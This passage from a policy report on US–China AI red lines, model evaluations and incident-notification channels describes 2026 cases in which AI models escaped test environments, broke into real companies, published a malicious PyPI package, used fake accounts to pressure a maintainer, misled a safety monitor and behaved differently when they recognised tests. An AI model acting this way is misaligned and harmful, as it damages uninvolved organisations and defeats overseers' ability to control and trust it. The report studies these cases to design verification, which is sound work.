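The deception line is the hardest to test, because a system able to cross it might also be able to pass the test. Testers can partly address this by setting up a case where they already know the answer. For example, they could train a model to hide an ability they had measured earlier, then see whether a second team finds it. If the second team fails, its reports of finding no hidden abilities in other models are less reliable.

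The self-improvement half of the first line is hard to test because it makes an exception for human approval and assistance. By September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was leading more than a quarter of the company's research and development work and collaborating with staff on more than 90% of tasks, according to AFP's *Anthropic says AI systems moving towards building themselves* (2026). Staff presumably approved that work, so it probably doesn't cross the line. The wording would apply in the same way if the AI-led share rose to 95% and staff still signed off on the results, although the risk would be very different.

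### Self-replication, from sentence to test

Self-copying looks like the easiest of the five red lines to test, because an attempt ends with a second copy either running or not. A Chinese and a British research team both tested for it early and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* in December 2024. They connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72 billion), to software that let them run commands on a computer, and told each model to replicate itself. A trial counted as a success if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In a 2025 follow-up, the team found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

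The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench* in April 2025. Its researchers identified what a model would need to do to spread in the real world, where its weights would be protected: obtain money and computing power, steal the weights, install them elsewhere and stay in operation. They wrote 86 tasks, in 20 groups, to test these abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups and on the hardest versions of 9. Claude could rent cloud servers, but the models struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication.

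The British team examined a stronger model than either of Fudan's and reached the milder conclusion. Neither team was wrong, because they tested different abilities. The Fudan researchers tested whether a model could copy files and start a program when told to, and the British researchers tested whether it could keep itself running while evading human control. The red line signed in Beijing could refer to either ability. But it arguably doesn't cover the Fudan result, since researchers who tell a model to copy itself and supply the tools have given it the approval and assistance that the red line requires.

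The scores also mean different things. AISI counted a task as the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time on a single attempt has a

$$1-(1-0.07)^{10} \approx 52\%$$

chance of at least one success in ten, so it would score above 50%. A negotiator who put AISI's 50% next to Fudan's 50% for Llama would be comparing very different levels of reliability.

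Success on AISI's self-replication tests has since risen, from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, though AISI still thought an attempt unlikely to succeed in real conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. One of Anthropic's models ran into the kind of identity check that had stopped earlier models. It needed an email address to open an account, couldn't pay for the phone number that most providers required, and eventually found a free provider that worked. Anthropic reported that none of its models copied itself out of its test environment. In these incidents, models therefore did some of the tasks on AISI's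 list on the real internet, but not all of them.

If the United States and China agreed on a task, they would then need a threshold. They might decide that a model crosses the line if it succeeds in more than 1% of attempts. To be 95% confident that a model is below that rate, testers would have to see no success in 299 attempts, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%. Ten failures in ten attempts would rule out only success rates above about 26% with the same confidence. Even a 1% threshold may be far too high if thousands of copies of a system are running and only one has to escape.

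The two states would also have to agree on the testers' access to the model. A model that refuses to copy itself might still be able to, so the testers would want a version without safety training, which is the version a developer least wants to give a foreign government. The choice of tools also matters, because a model with better software around it will do better on the tests.

Whether anyone believes a test result depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Researchers anywhere could download Llama and Qwen and repeat the Fudan trials, so an American who distrusts a Chinese university can check its work. The most capable American models stay on their developers' servers, and outsiders can repeat a test on them only with the developer's help.

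### Why a test report would not persuade a rival

If Anthropic or OpenAI sent Beijing a report showing no successful copy in 299 attempts, Chinese officials could not tell whether the company had tested the model it was actually using. It could have tested a weaker version, or retrained the model the following week. Some of the most capable models are also never released to the public. One of the models that broke into real systems in Anthropic's tests was an internal research model.

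A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic simulated one of the 2026 incidents. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, committed a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure could therefore overstate how often they would act harmfully on the real internet, or understate it if models are generally more careful when they suspect a test.

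Even close partners interpret such results differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. The two had cooperated closely and had excellent access, while Chinese and American officials would start with much less of both.

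An OpenAI researcher's *Personal Statement on AI Risk* argues that models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave if people could not watch or control them. This is a serious problem for the red lines on power seeking and deception. It is less serious for red lines on what a model is able to do, such as copy itself or hack, because a model can't fake success at these tasks. But a test that finds no such ability is reliable only if the model was trying, since it could fail on purpose.

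Chinese testers could reduce these doubts by running the tests themselves with full access to the model, but that access would let them copy it. They would also have to keep the questions secret from the Americans, because a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. The questions for the weapons red line would also reveal what a government knows about building weapons.

The tests can be dangerous too. All the Anthropic incidents of 2026 happened during security tests. If American and Chinese engineers jointly tested a model's hacking ability and the model got into a hospital's network, each government would suspect the other of arranging it.

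### Authenticating an evaluation

Scher and Thiergart divide the problem into making sure testers have the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. For the first two, they suggest trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that rely on the kind of security features some Nvidia chips already have.

A test between rivals might then go as follows:

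1. The developer gives both governments a hash of the model's weights.
2. Engineers from both countries read and approve the program that will run the test.
3. The developer loads the encrypted weights into the sealed area and the testers load their encrypted questions.
4. The processor signs a statement of which software and weights it is running, and the program releases only the agreed result, such as the number of successes.
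5. Inspectors later ask randomly chosen servers that serve customers for the same kind of statement and compare the hashes.

The last step deals with the switched model, because a mismatched hash would show that the company is using a model it didn't submit. This check works only on servers the inspectors know about. It also doesn't cover the software around a model, and the same weights can do much more with better tools. A copying or hacking test is harder to seal than a list of questions, since the model needs a network of machines to act on.

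Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of these techniques soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Beijing also might not trust a signed statement from an American chip. Scher and Thiergart also describe a mutually trusted AI system that would examine a model and report only its conclusions. This could check much more complicated properties without revealing secrets, but both governments would first have to establish that the system's reports were truthful.

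None of these methods fixes a bad test. An authenticated evaluation would prove to Beijing that a particular model got a particular score, but the score might still be a poor guide to what the model would do outside the test. Authentication is therefore most useful for the red lines on ability, where the tests are better. For power seeking, inspectors would probably learn more from records of what a model did in real use, though these contain customers' secrets as well as the developer's.

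### The security tests of 2026

The red line on cyberattacks was accidentally tested in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its escaped models had reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Each model was doing a standard exercise that involved breaking into a fictional target to find a hidden piece of data. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

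Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get further into a security company. The internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

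Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026).

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which was its normal practice at the time. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a foreign inspector limited to five runs would have had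 a 31% chance of seeing no such actions.

To cross the Beijing line, an attack must be both autonomous and seriously damaging. The Anthropic models clearly acted autonomously. In each run, a single model worked for about 10 to 34 hours with no person steering it. The harm is less clear. Anthropic's July account gives no figure for anyone's losses, and "several hundred rows" of data sounds modest.

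But the red line concerns ability, so a model can cross it without causing large losses. The models got in through weak passwords and other basic faults, which are also common in organisations where an intrusion would be very expensive. On a literal reading, they had probably crossed the line by the summer of 2026. The developers could reply that breaking into badly protected systems does not show that a model can cause serious losses, and the statement provides no way to settle the dispute.

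The answer would be different if the red line were worded differently. The Global Call for AI Red Lines lists, as one possible line, a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, including agents that can carry out a complete attack on well-defended targets on their own. The Anthropic incidents wouldn't cross that line, because the targets were poorly defended and no one had released the models without controls.

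The other red lines are also hard to apply. Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to pay for its phone number. This was an attempt to gain resources, but Anthropic found no goal beyond finishing the exercise, so whether it was "undue" is a subjective judgment. On deception, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Its reasoning also led one of Anthropic's automated monitors to classify the environment as simulated, and the monitor missed the attack. But Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, and misleading one monitor hardly counts as doing so "consistently".

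### Who was entitled to say so

No one was responsible for deciding whether the intrusions had crossed a red line. The Beijing signatories called for institutions with enforcement powers but did not create any, and governments had not adopted their red lines. Almost all the facts about the intrusions came from Anthropic, the company that built the models. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

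Anthropic was fairly open about the incidents, but its own accounts show that openness isn't enough. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as people intend. In September it withdrew that judgment. It had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and it now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity. Anthropic had every record, yet it needed two attempts to count the incidents and changed its mind about their cause. A rival government reading the first report would have been misled, even though no one had lied to it.

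The company's tests before release had not revealed the problem either. None included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Anthropic published the record of the Mythos 5 attack on PyPI and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate for at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. An independent American investigation should have considerable credibility in Washington. Chinese officials can study the published record, but they can't tell whether it is complete, and they had no part in choosing the investigators.

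Arrangements for one government to notify another of such an incident would help establish the facts, but someone would still have to decide whether those facts meant a red line had been crossed.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on "operational" red lines with "robust" enforcement by the end of 2026. By July 2026 more than 300 prominent people had signed, including the four founders of IDAIS and OpenAI's chief scientist. The Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) signed as an organisation. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that turning the words into action would be difficult.

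The organisers' detailed plan was less ambitious than the text people signed. They hoped that by the end of 2026 there would be either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement by willing countries launching them, neither of which would put red lines into operation. The organisers also declined to endorse particular lines, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. At their six workshops in five countries, the same six subjects kept coming up, including loss of control, offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction.

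With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments do not appear to have met even the smaller goal, though they have moved towards it. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, mentions AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. It asks UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The 22 listed signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but nobody from the United States or China.

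Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went a little further in Paris on 9 November. They committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publishing the non-sensitive results in a standard format, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). A standard format would prevent confusions like the one between the Fudan and AISI percentages, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had tested the right model. The signatories' commitment to verification is also hard to judge, because the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists it among the matters needing urgent results and the Canadian text does not. The United States and China were again not among the governments.

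On 24 September the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, which run the Global Call, made a narrower request in a joint statement with the event series AI Safety Connect. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, until developers can do it safely. The signatories object that companies set, measure and judge their own limits, and want a common threshold that an independent party verifies. Auditors would choose what to test and be free to publish the results.

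This request improves on the Beijing line in one respect, because it says who should do the checking, but it still lacks a threshold. The obvious measure is the share of research that AI leads, which depends on how each company defines "leading". Checking that share in a rival country would require either inspectors inside the company or evidence from how it uses its chips. In *We must pressure AI companies*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Brakel (2026) therefore asks governments to invest in hardware verification so that a later agreement could include both China and the United States.

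### Whether to start with vague lines

The best argument for vague red lines is that people sign them. At a meeting during the launch of the Global Call, the physicist Anthony Aguirre described support for red lines as "a very strong consensus", according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus couldn't fully endorse the word "soon" and disagreed with the text about what current models do, but he explains in *AI red lines* that he signed because he thought people had done too little about the risks. A draft that set a pass mark would have lost signatures like his, and probably those of several companies.

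Vague red lines also stay useful for longer. If the Beijing signatories had adopted the Fudan task as their test, models that anyone can download would have failed it within nine months, and governments would have had to abandon the line or ignore the violation. The signatories' general wording still describes something worth preventing. It can also guide research, as it did when the Fudan team used "red line" in its title and made it the subject of its experiment.

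The case against vague red lines is that they fail when someone needs them. When models broke into real companies in 2026, the Beijing wording gave neither government grounds to demand anything. Vague wording could even do harm, because each side could accuse the other's companies of crossing a line while clearing its own. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Global Call's organisers cite as proof that rivals can cooperate, has no verification system, and the Soviet Union expanded a secret weapons programme after signing it.

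Vague red lines are defensible in a first agreement if the governments also agree on who will interpret them. After the incidents of July 2026, a panel of American and Chinese specialists with the right to see the records and ask questions would have helped more than a numerical definition of "serious" losses. Even if the panel had disagreed about whether the line had been crossed, it could have produced a shared account of what the models did and then used that case to write the first pass mark. The leaders' call for a body to convene states at capability thresholds is similar, but that body would need the participation of the two countries that build most of the models.

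## Emergency agreements and incident notification

During an AI incident, officials urgently need to know whether another government is attacking them, but specialists reviewing it afterwards can take weeks to establish what happened. An emergency protocol is an advance agreement on when one government warns another about a dangerous AI incident, who sends the warning and what both do next.

Some incidents in 2026 could easily have caused this sort of alarm. During an internal exercise in June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If it had entered a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing would have had little reason to assume an accident. Chinese models could also alarm Washington. The German Marshall Fund's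 *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) includes Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, among the models that acted outside the intended limits of safety tests.

### The steps of a protocol

A complete protocol would have seven steps:

1. A company or government agency detects that an AI system is causing serious harm.
2. Officials compare the facts with a tripwire that both governments agreed on beforehand.
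3. Someone with the authority to do so decides to notify the other government.
4. A duty officer contacts a named counterpart.
5. The message says what is happening, whether it is continuing, what the sender knows about the cause and what help the sender wants.
6. Both governments take steps they have already planned, such as blocking the same servers.
7. Specialists from both countries review the incident and correct the protocol.

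### An attack on banks in both countries

Suppose that at 1 p.m. New York time on a Friday in January, AI agents start breaking into payment systems at banks in New York and Shanghai, where it is 2 a.m. on Saturday. A criminal group is running a Chinese open-weight model on rented American servers, but neither the American nor the Chinese government knows this yet. Each government will soon have evidence pointing to the other country.

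The attack could go undetected for hours, because failed payments look like an ordinary fault. The company renting out the servers might recognise it sooner, but would need to know whom to tell.

A tripwire that requires proof that AI agents caused the damage will trigger late, since investigators often establish the cause last, but it will also trigger for ordinary software failures if the only requirement is that payments stop at two large banks. The governments could use both versions, sending a short provisional notice when payments stop and starting the full protocol once they have evidence of AI involvement.

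The decision to notify could stall for longer. The US Treasury might want to warn Beijing while an intelligence agency objects that the warning would reveal what the agency can see on foreign networks. Other officials might not want to admit that the attack is coming from American servers. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, a model worked for about 10 to 34 hours, so a day of meetings could outlast the attack. One remedy is to send the notice automatically two hours after the tripwire is triggered, unless a named official stops it and takes responsibility for the delay.

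The duty officer in Beijing may be awake but lack the authority to reply. That matters less if the officer can pass the message to the banks.

The contents of the message determine whether anyone believes it. Suppose Chinese officials initially think there is a 50% chance that Washington ordered the attack. They expect an innocent American government to send a denial 90% of the time, and a guilty one to send a false denial 60% of the time. After receiving a denial, they should put the probability of guilt at

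$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 40\%$$

The denial has barely helped. Now suppose the message also lists the servers the agents are using, so that Chinese banks can block them. An innocent government might have the list and send it 60% of the time. A guilty one would rarely sabotage its own attack, so it might send the list only 5% of the time. The probability of guilt then falls to about 8%.

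These numbers are invented, but the minimum message should include information that would spoil a deliberate attack. Unfortunately, this is also the information an intelligence agency would most want to withhold.

The joint steps depend on both countries. American officials can get the rented servers switched off, but the group may move to servers elsewhere. The Chinese developer can explain how its model behaves but cannot recall the copies. Investigators would also want the banks' records, which contain customers' data that neither country would readily hand over.

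By the time of the review, American officials would be tempted to blame the Chinese model, while Chinese officials would be tempted to blame the American servers. The reviewers would be more likely to finish if they first agreed on a timeline of events and left the question of blame to someone else.

### Incidents at sea and unanswered calls

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar risk of misreading each other at sea, where for years their warships and aircraft had harassed each other and sometimes collided. In May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Ships watching the other navy had to keep a safe distance and use agreed signals. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their naval attachés, and the agreement provided for an annual review.

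The agreement governed what crews did before anything went wrong, without limiting the size of either navy, and the people who ran the ships discussed the incidents with each other. An AI protocol should likewise do more than provide a telephone number. It should at least include some rules of conduct, such as requiring developers to disconnect hacking tests from the internet, and give the engineers who run the models a way to talk to each other.

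AI incidents are harder to handle than naval ones in two respects. A captain could usually see which country's ship was approaching, but the banks in the example cannot see who is behind the agents. The navies also owned their ships, while private companies own most of the advanced models. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) identifies private-sector involvement as missing from the American proposal for an AI alert system.

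Direct lines between the United States and China have a discouraging record. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, a better line would not have helped, because China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

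An AI channel should therefore carry written notices that are useful even if nobody replies. For example, if an American notice listed servers to block, Chinese banks could block them without any Chinese official speaking to Washington. Regular test messages would also let officials find out before an emergency whether anyone was reading them.

### Two unofficial designs

The 2024 IDAIS statement from Venice calls on states to set up authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents within their borders. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together, in addition to their work in the proposed international body. The statement calls for these preparations however quickly advanced AI arrives.

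This outlines most of the protocol, including the joint response, but it relies on AI safety authorities, which usually test models and write standards. They may be able to judge whether a model is dangerous but have no power to switch off a server or warn a bank, and they may have no one on duty overnight. The plan would also take a long time if it first required a new international body.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report by Godek and Elmgren for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes something narrower, a dialogue called AIRID between only the United States and China. The two countries would use it to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, establish notification procedures and consult each other after an incident.

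Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups for military and non-military subjects. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity representatives and people from industry. This would help with detection in the bank example because the server company would already know whom to call. Existing defence channels would handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as an autonomous vessel getting too close to a warship. The two governments would introduce the arrangement in phases, so they would not need to staff every subgroup at the start.

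AIRID's four functions do not include joint action during an incident. The notification procedures could include it, but the two governments in the bank example would need more than a notice and a later consultation. The Venice design is stronger on this point because it includes a contingency plan.

The governments could begin by agreeing on which of a few past cases would have required a notice. If they had to finish their definitions before opening a channel, they could spend years discussing what counts as an incident.

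Godek and Elmgren modelled AIRID on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea and in the air since 1998. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both countries see some value in taking part. The MMCA's history only partly supports this, because China suspended the meetings in August 2022 in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, and they did not resume until 2024. A political dispute can stop even regular meetings, so AIRID's notification procedures should keep working without them.

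### What the two governments agreed

On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

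Accounts of the Washington summit that followed seem to conflict. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They last edited the article in the early evening of 25 September, Washington time. Less than six hours later, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing that the two countries had agreed to establish the channel.

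Beijing confirmed this on 26 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel together as the seventh of eight items. According to the statement, the two militaries also plan to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The governments announced a political commitment in parallel statements, but neither published a signed AI agreement or any procedures. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the arrangements have no enforcement or verification. She compares them to confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce misunderstanding.

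The American statement covers "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one covers "AI incidents". The difference may be only branding, but it would matter if the Americans reserved "super intelligence" for the most advanced models, because many serious incidents could involve cheaper ones.

On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue "and other channels". Beijing had accepted a bilateral warning system, but it did not accept that the two countries should set the rules between them. When a journalist asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

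Bessent gave a little more detail in November, describing a direct way for each government to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. In the bank example, that wording leaves it unclear which government should send the warning, because the model is Chinese, the servers are American and neither government is running the attack. A better rule would require whichever government first learns of an attack to notify the other.

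In his remarks, Bessent did not give a start date or explain how officials would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, there was still no public information about who would staff the channel, which incidents would require a notice or what the recipient should do.

Trump and Xi did not settle these details in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel is operating. They may have exchanged contact details privately, but a working system would also need procedures that banks, developers and duty officers know about.

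| Part of the protocol | Venice statement | AIRID | Official channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | States, through an international body | United States and China | United States and China |
| Tripwire | For safety authorities to agree | Shared definitions, then notification procedures | None published |
| Contact | National safety authorities | Lead agencies for each subgroup | None published |
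| Role for companies | Disclosures and audits | Seats in the subgroups | None announced |
| Joint steps | Global contingency plan | Not among the four functions | None published |
| Later review | Regular updates to verified practices | Consultation and review | None published |

### Whether unofficial work prepared the channel

There is little evidence that unofficial work prepared the American proposal. The Venice statement came two years earlier, but the shared terms, "incident" and "channel", are ordinary in diplomacy, and the governments adopted none of the statement's more distinctive parts, such as tripwires or a contingency plan. AIRID is more specific, but Godek and Elmgren's summary may have come after the proposal. They wrote it in a month when officials were due to discuss AI risks, which could have been September or November 2026.

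No public record appears to show that either design reached the officials who wrote the proposal. The idea more likely came from the crisis lines governments have used since the Cold War, and the summer's incidents gave American officials an obvious reason to want one for AI. Private conversations may still have helped, particularly in persuading Chinese officials that a warning system would not commit them to anything else.

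Unofficial groups could make a clearer contribution now, because the governments have agreed on a channel without publishing a design. A Track II meeting could work through the bank example with former officials, bankers and engineers to find out where they get stuck. If they could not agree on when to send a notice, they would have found the problem without causing a diplomatic incident.

Scientists in unofficial dialogues could not operate an incident notification channel themselves. A Chinese bank, for example, is unlikely to shut down its payment system because a retired American diplomat called a professor in Beijing. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan said at a Brookings event in October that official dialogue matters because it brings Beijing's support, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

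### Why governments accept a warning channel before chip checks

A warning channel is much less intrusive for a government than an inspection of its data centres, because no foreign inspector needs to enter a building or examine a chip. The sender decides what to disclose, and the recipient can often check a warning for itself, for example by looking for traffic from the listed servers. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue with Brookings, told Lim and Kok that the system would not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable.

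A warning channel also lets the competition continue, because neither country has to slow down or give the other any computing power. Trump agreed to the alert system in September while telling reporters he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead, according to The Straits Times. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. A proposal to inspect chips would have become part of that dispute, but a warning channel could survive it.

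The same features limit what the channel can do. A government that hides an incident breaks no published rule, and the other government may never find out. Sending a warning is also risky because it may reveal a weakness or give the recipient material for a public accusation. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with their government's awareness. Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether Washington would treat a notice about a Chinese model as a warning or use it as evidence for another accusation.

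Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the two countries could readily set up the channel but doubts they will use it effectively. This is the best objection to the channel, because an unused line can't prevent misunderstandings and could even do harm if officials took silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

The governments can reduce this risk by using the channel before they need it. Chan suggests "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents of concern, including information that is already public. The two sides could begin with Anthropic's published record of the PyPI attack. American officials would draft the notice they would have sent, and Chinese officials would list what else they would have needed to know. They could then do the same for an incident involving a Chinese model. Neither government would reveal any secrets, and they would have two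 agreed examples for writing the first tripwire.

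## Verification expertise: nuclear test monitoring and the AI dialogues compared

A warning channel needs little verification, but limits on training runs and red lines for AI behaviour need a great deal. Scientists from rival countries have worked on this kind of problem before. The signatories of the 2024 Beijing statement wrote that cooperation between scientists and governments in the Cold War "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" (IDAIS, 2025). Two episodes from the history of nuclear testing most closely resemble what the AI scientists are attempting. In 1962, scientists proposed sealed monitoring stations, but governments failed to agree on how to use them. In 1986, an American environmental group got American seismometers installed near the main Soviet test site.

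### The sealed stations of 1962

Governments could detect most nuclear tests in the air or the sea from far away. Underground tests were harder to detect because their tremors resemble those of small earthquakes. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, reports that the first negotiators, experts from East and West, had data from only one contained underground explosion when they met in Geneva in 1958. They still recommended a network of 160 to 170 land stations. Its British designer expected it to identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

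Inspectors might have to visit the site of any event the network couldn't identify. The United States wanted technical criteria to trigger these visits automatically, while the Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy. Data from American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that far more earthquakes resembled explosions than the experts had assumed. An American physicist also worked out that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge cavity. Hans Bethe, who helped present this theory in Geneva, recalled that the Soviet delegates "seemed stunned", since it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale.

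The scientists' proposal came out of the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in September 1962. Pugwash is a series of meetings, begun in 1957, at which scientists discuss how science affects world affairs. Three Americans and three Soviets suggested sealed automatic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes, that would record tremors inside a country. The conference was an unlikely setting for a practical idea. Dyson (1962), in *Pugwash 1962*, called it large and formal, and reported that everyone who had also attended a small meeting in Cambridge the month before found that one much more useful.

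The idea reached the official talks within about two months. After the Cuban missile crisis in October, the Soviet government said it would consider black boxes, and in November it formally proposed them. It later suggested three sites and agreed that international staff could help install the equipment. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (Federation of American Scientists, FAS Newsletter, 1963) described each box as a large underground vault that would stay sealed between visits from an international commission, so no foreign crew would have to live at the station.

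But the Soviet government wanted the boxes to replace on-site inspections, and the American government would accept them only as a supplement. In private talks that ended on 31 January 1963, the Americans thought seven stations might be enough, and the Soviets would accept only three. President Kennedy wanted 8 to 10 inspections a year, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered 2 or 3.

These gaps mattered, even though they look small enough to settle by meeting halfway. American officials expected about 75 Soviet earthquakes a year to remain unidentified, and by March they were asking for seven inspections. They estimated that black boxes would improve identification by 15% to 60%. If that meant identifying 15% to 60% of the 75, 30 to 64 would remain. Seven random inspections would have had an 11% to 23% chance of reaching a secret test hidden among them, compared with 5% to 10% for three.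 The real chances would have been better, because the Americans planned to use location and intelligence to choose the most suspicious events.

In July 1963 the governments settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty doesn't mention verification, because the governments assumed they could detect such tests from outside the testing country. Countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

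More seismological expertise would probably not have saved the comprehensive ban. The American delegation in Moscow tried to arrange for its only seismologist, Frank Press, to meet Soviet colleagues, but was told that they were all away or unavailable. Richards and Zavales also doubt that the US Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty even if the two sides had agreed on the number of inspections.

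By the four tests for claims of influence, the case for the black boxes is fairly strong on timing and on the match between the proposal and the official text. It is weaker on whether there was a likelier source. In March 1959, a panel advising President Eisenhower's government had already recommended unmanned seismic stations, so American officials didn't need to get the idea from Pugwash. The Pugwash group more likely helped by making the idea seem less American, since Khrushchev could more easily adopt a proposal backed by three Soviet scientists than one from a US government panel.

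Pugwash's organisers went further in the Pugwash Newsletter (1964), expressing "little doubt" that the conferences had inspired a different Soviet disarmament proposal in 1962. They pointed to the close match between ideas discussed at Pugwash and in Geneva. This match is weak evidence of influence, since both groups were discussing the same problems at the same time.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

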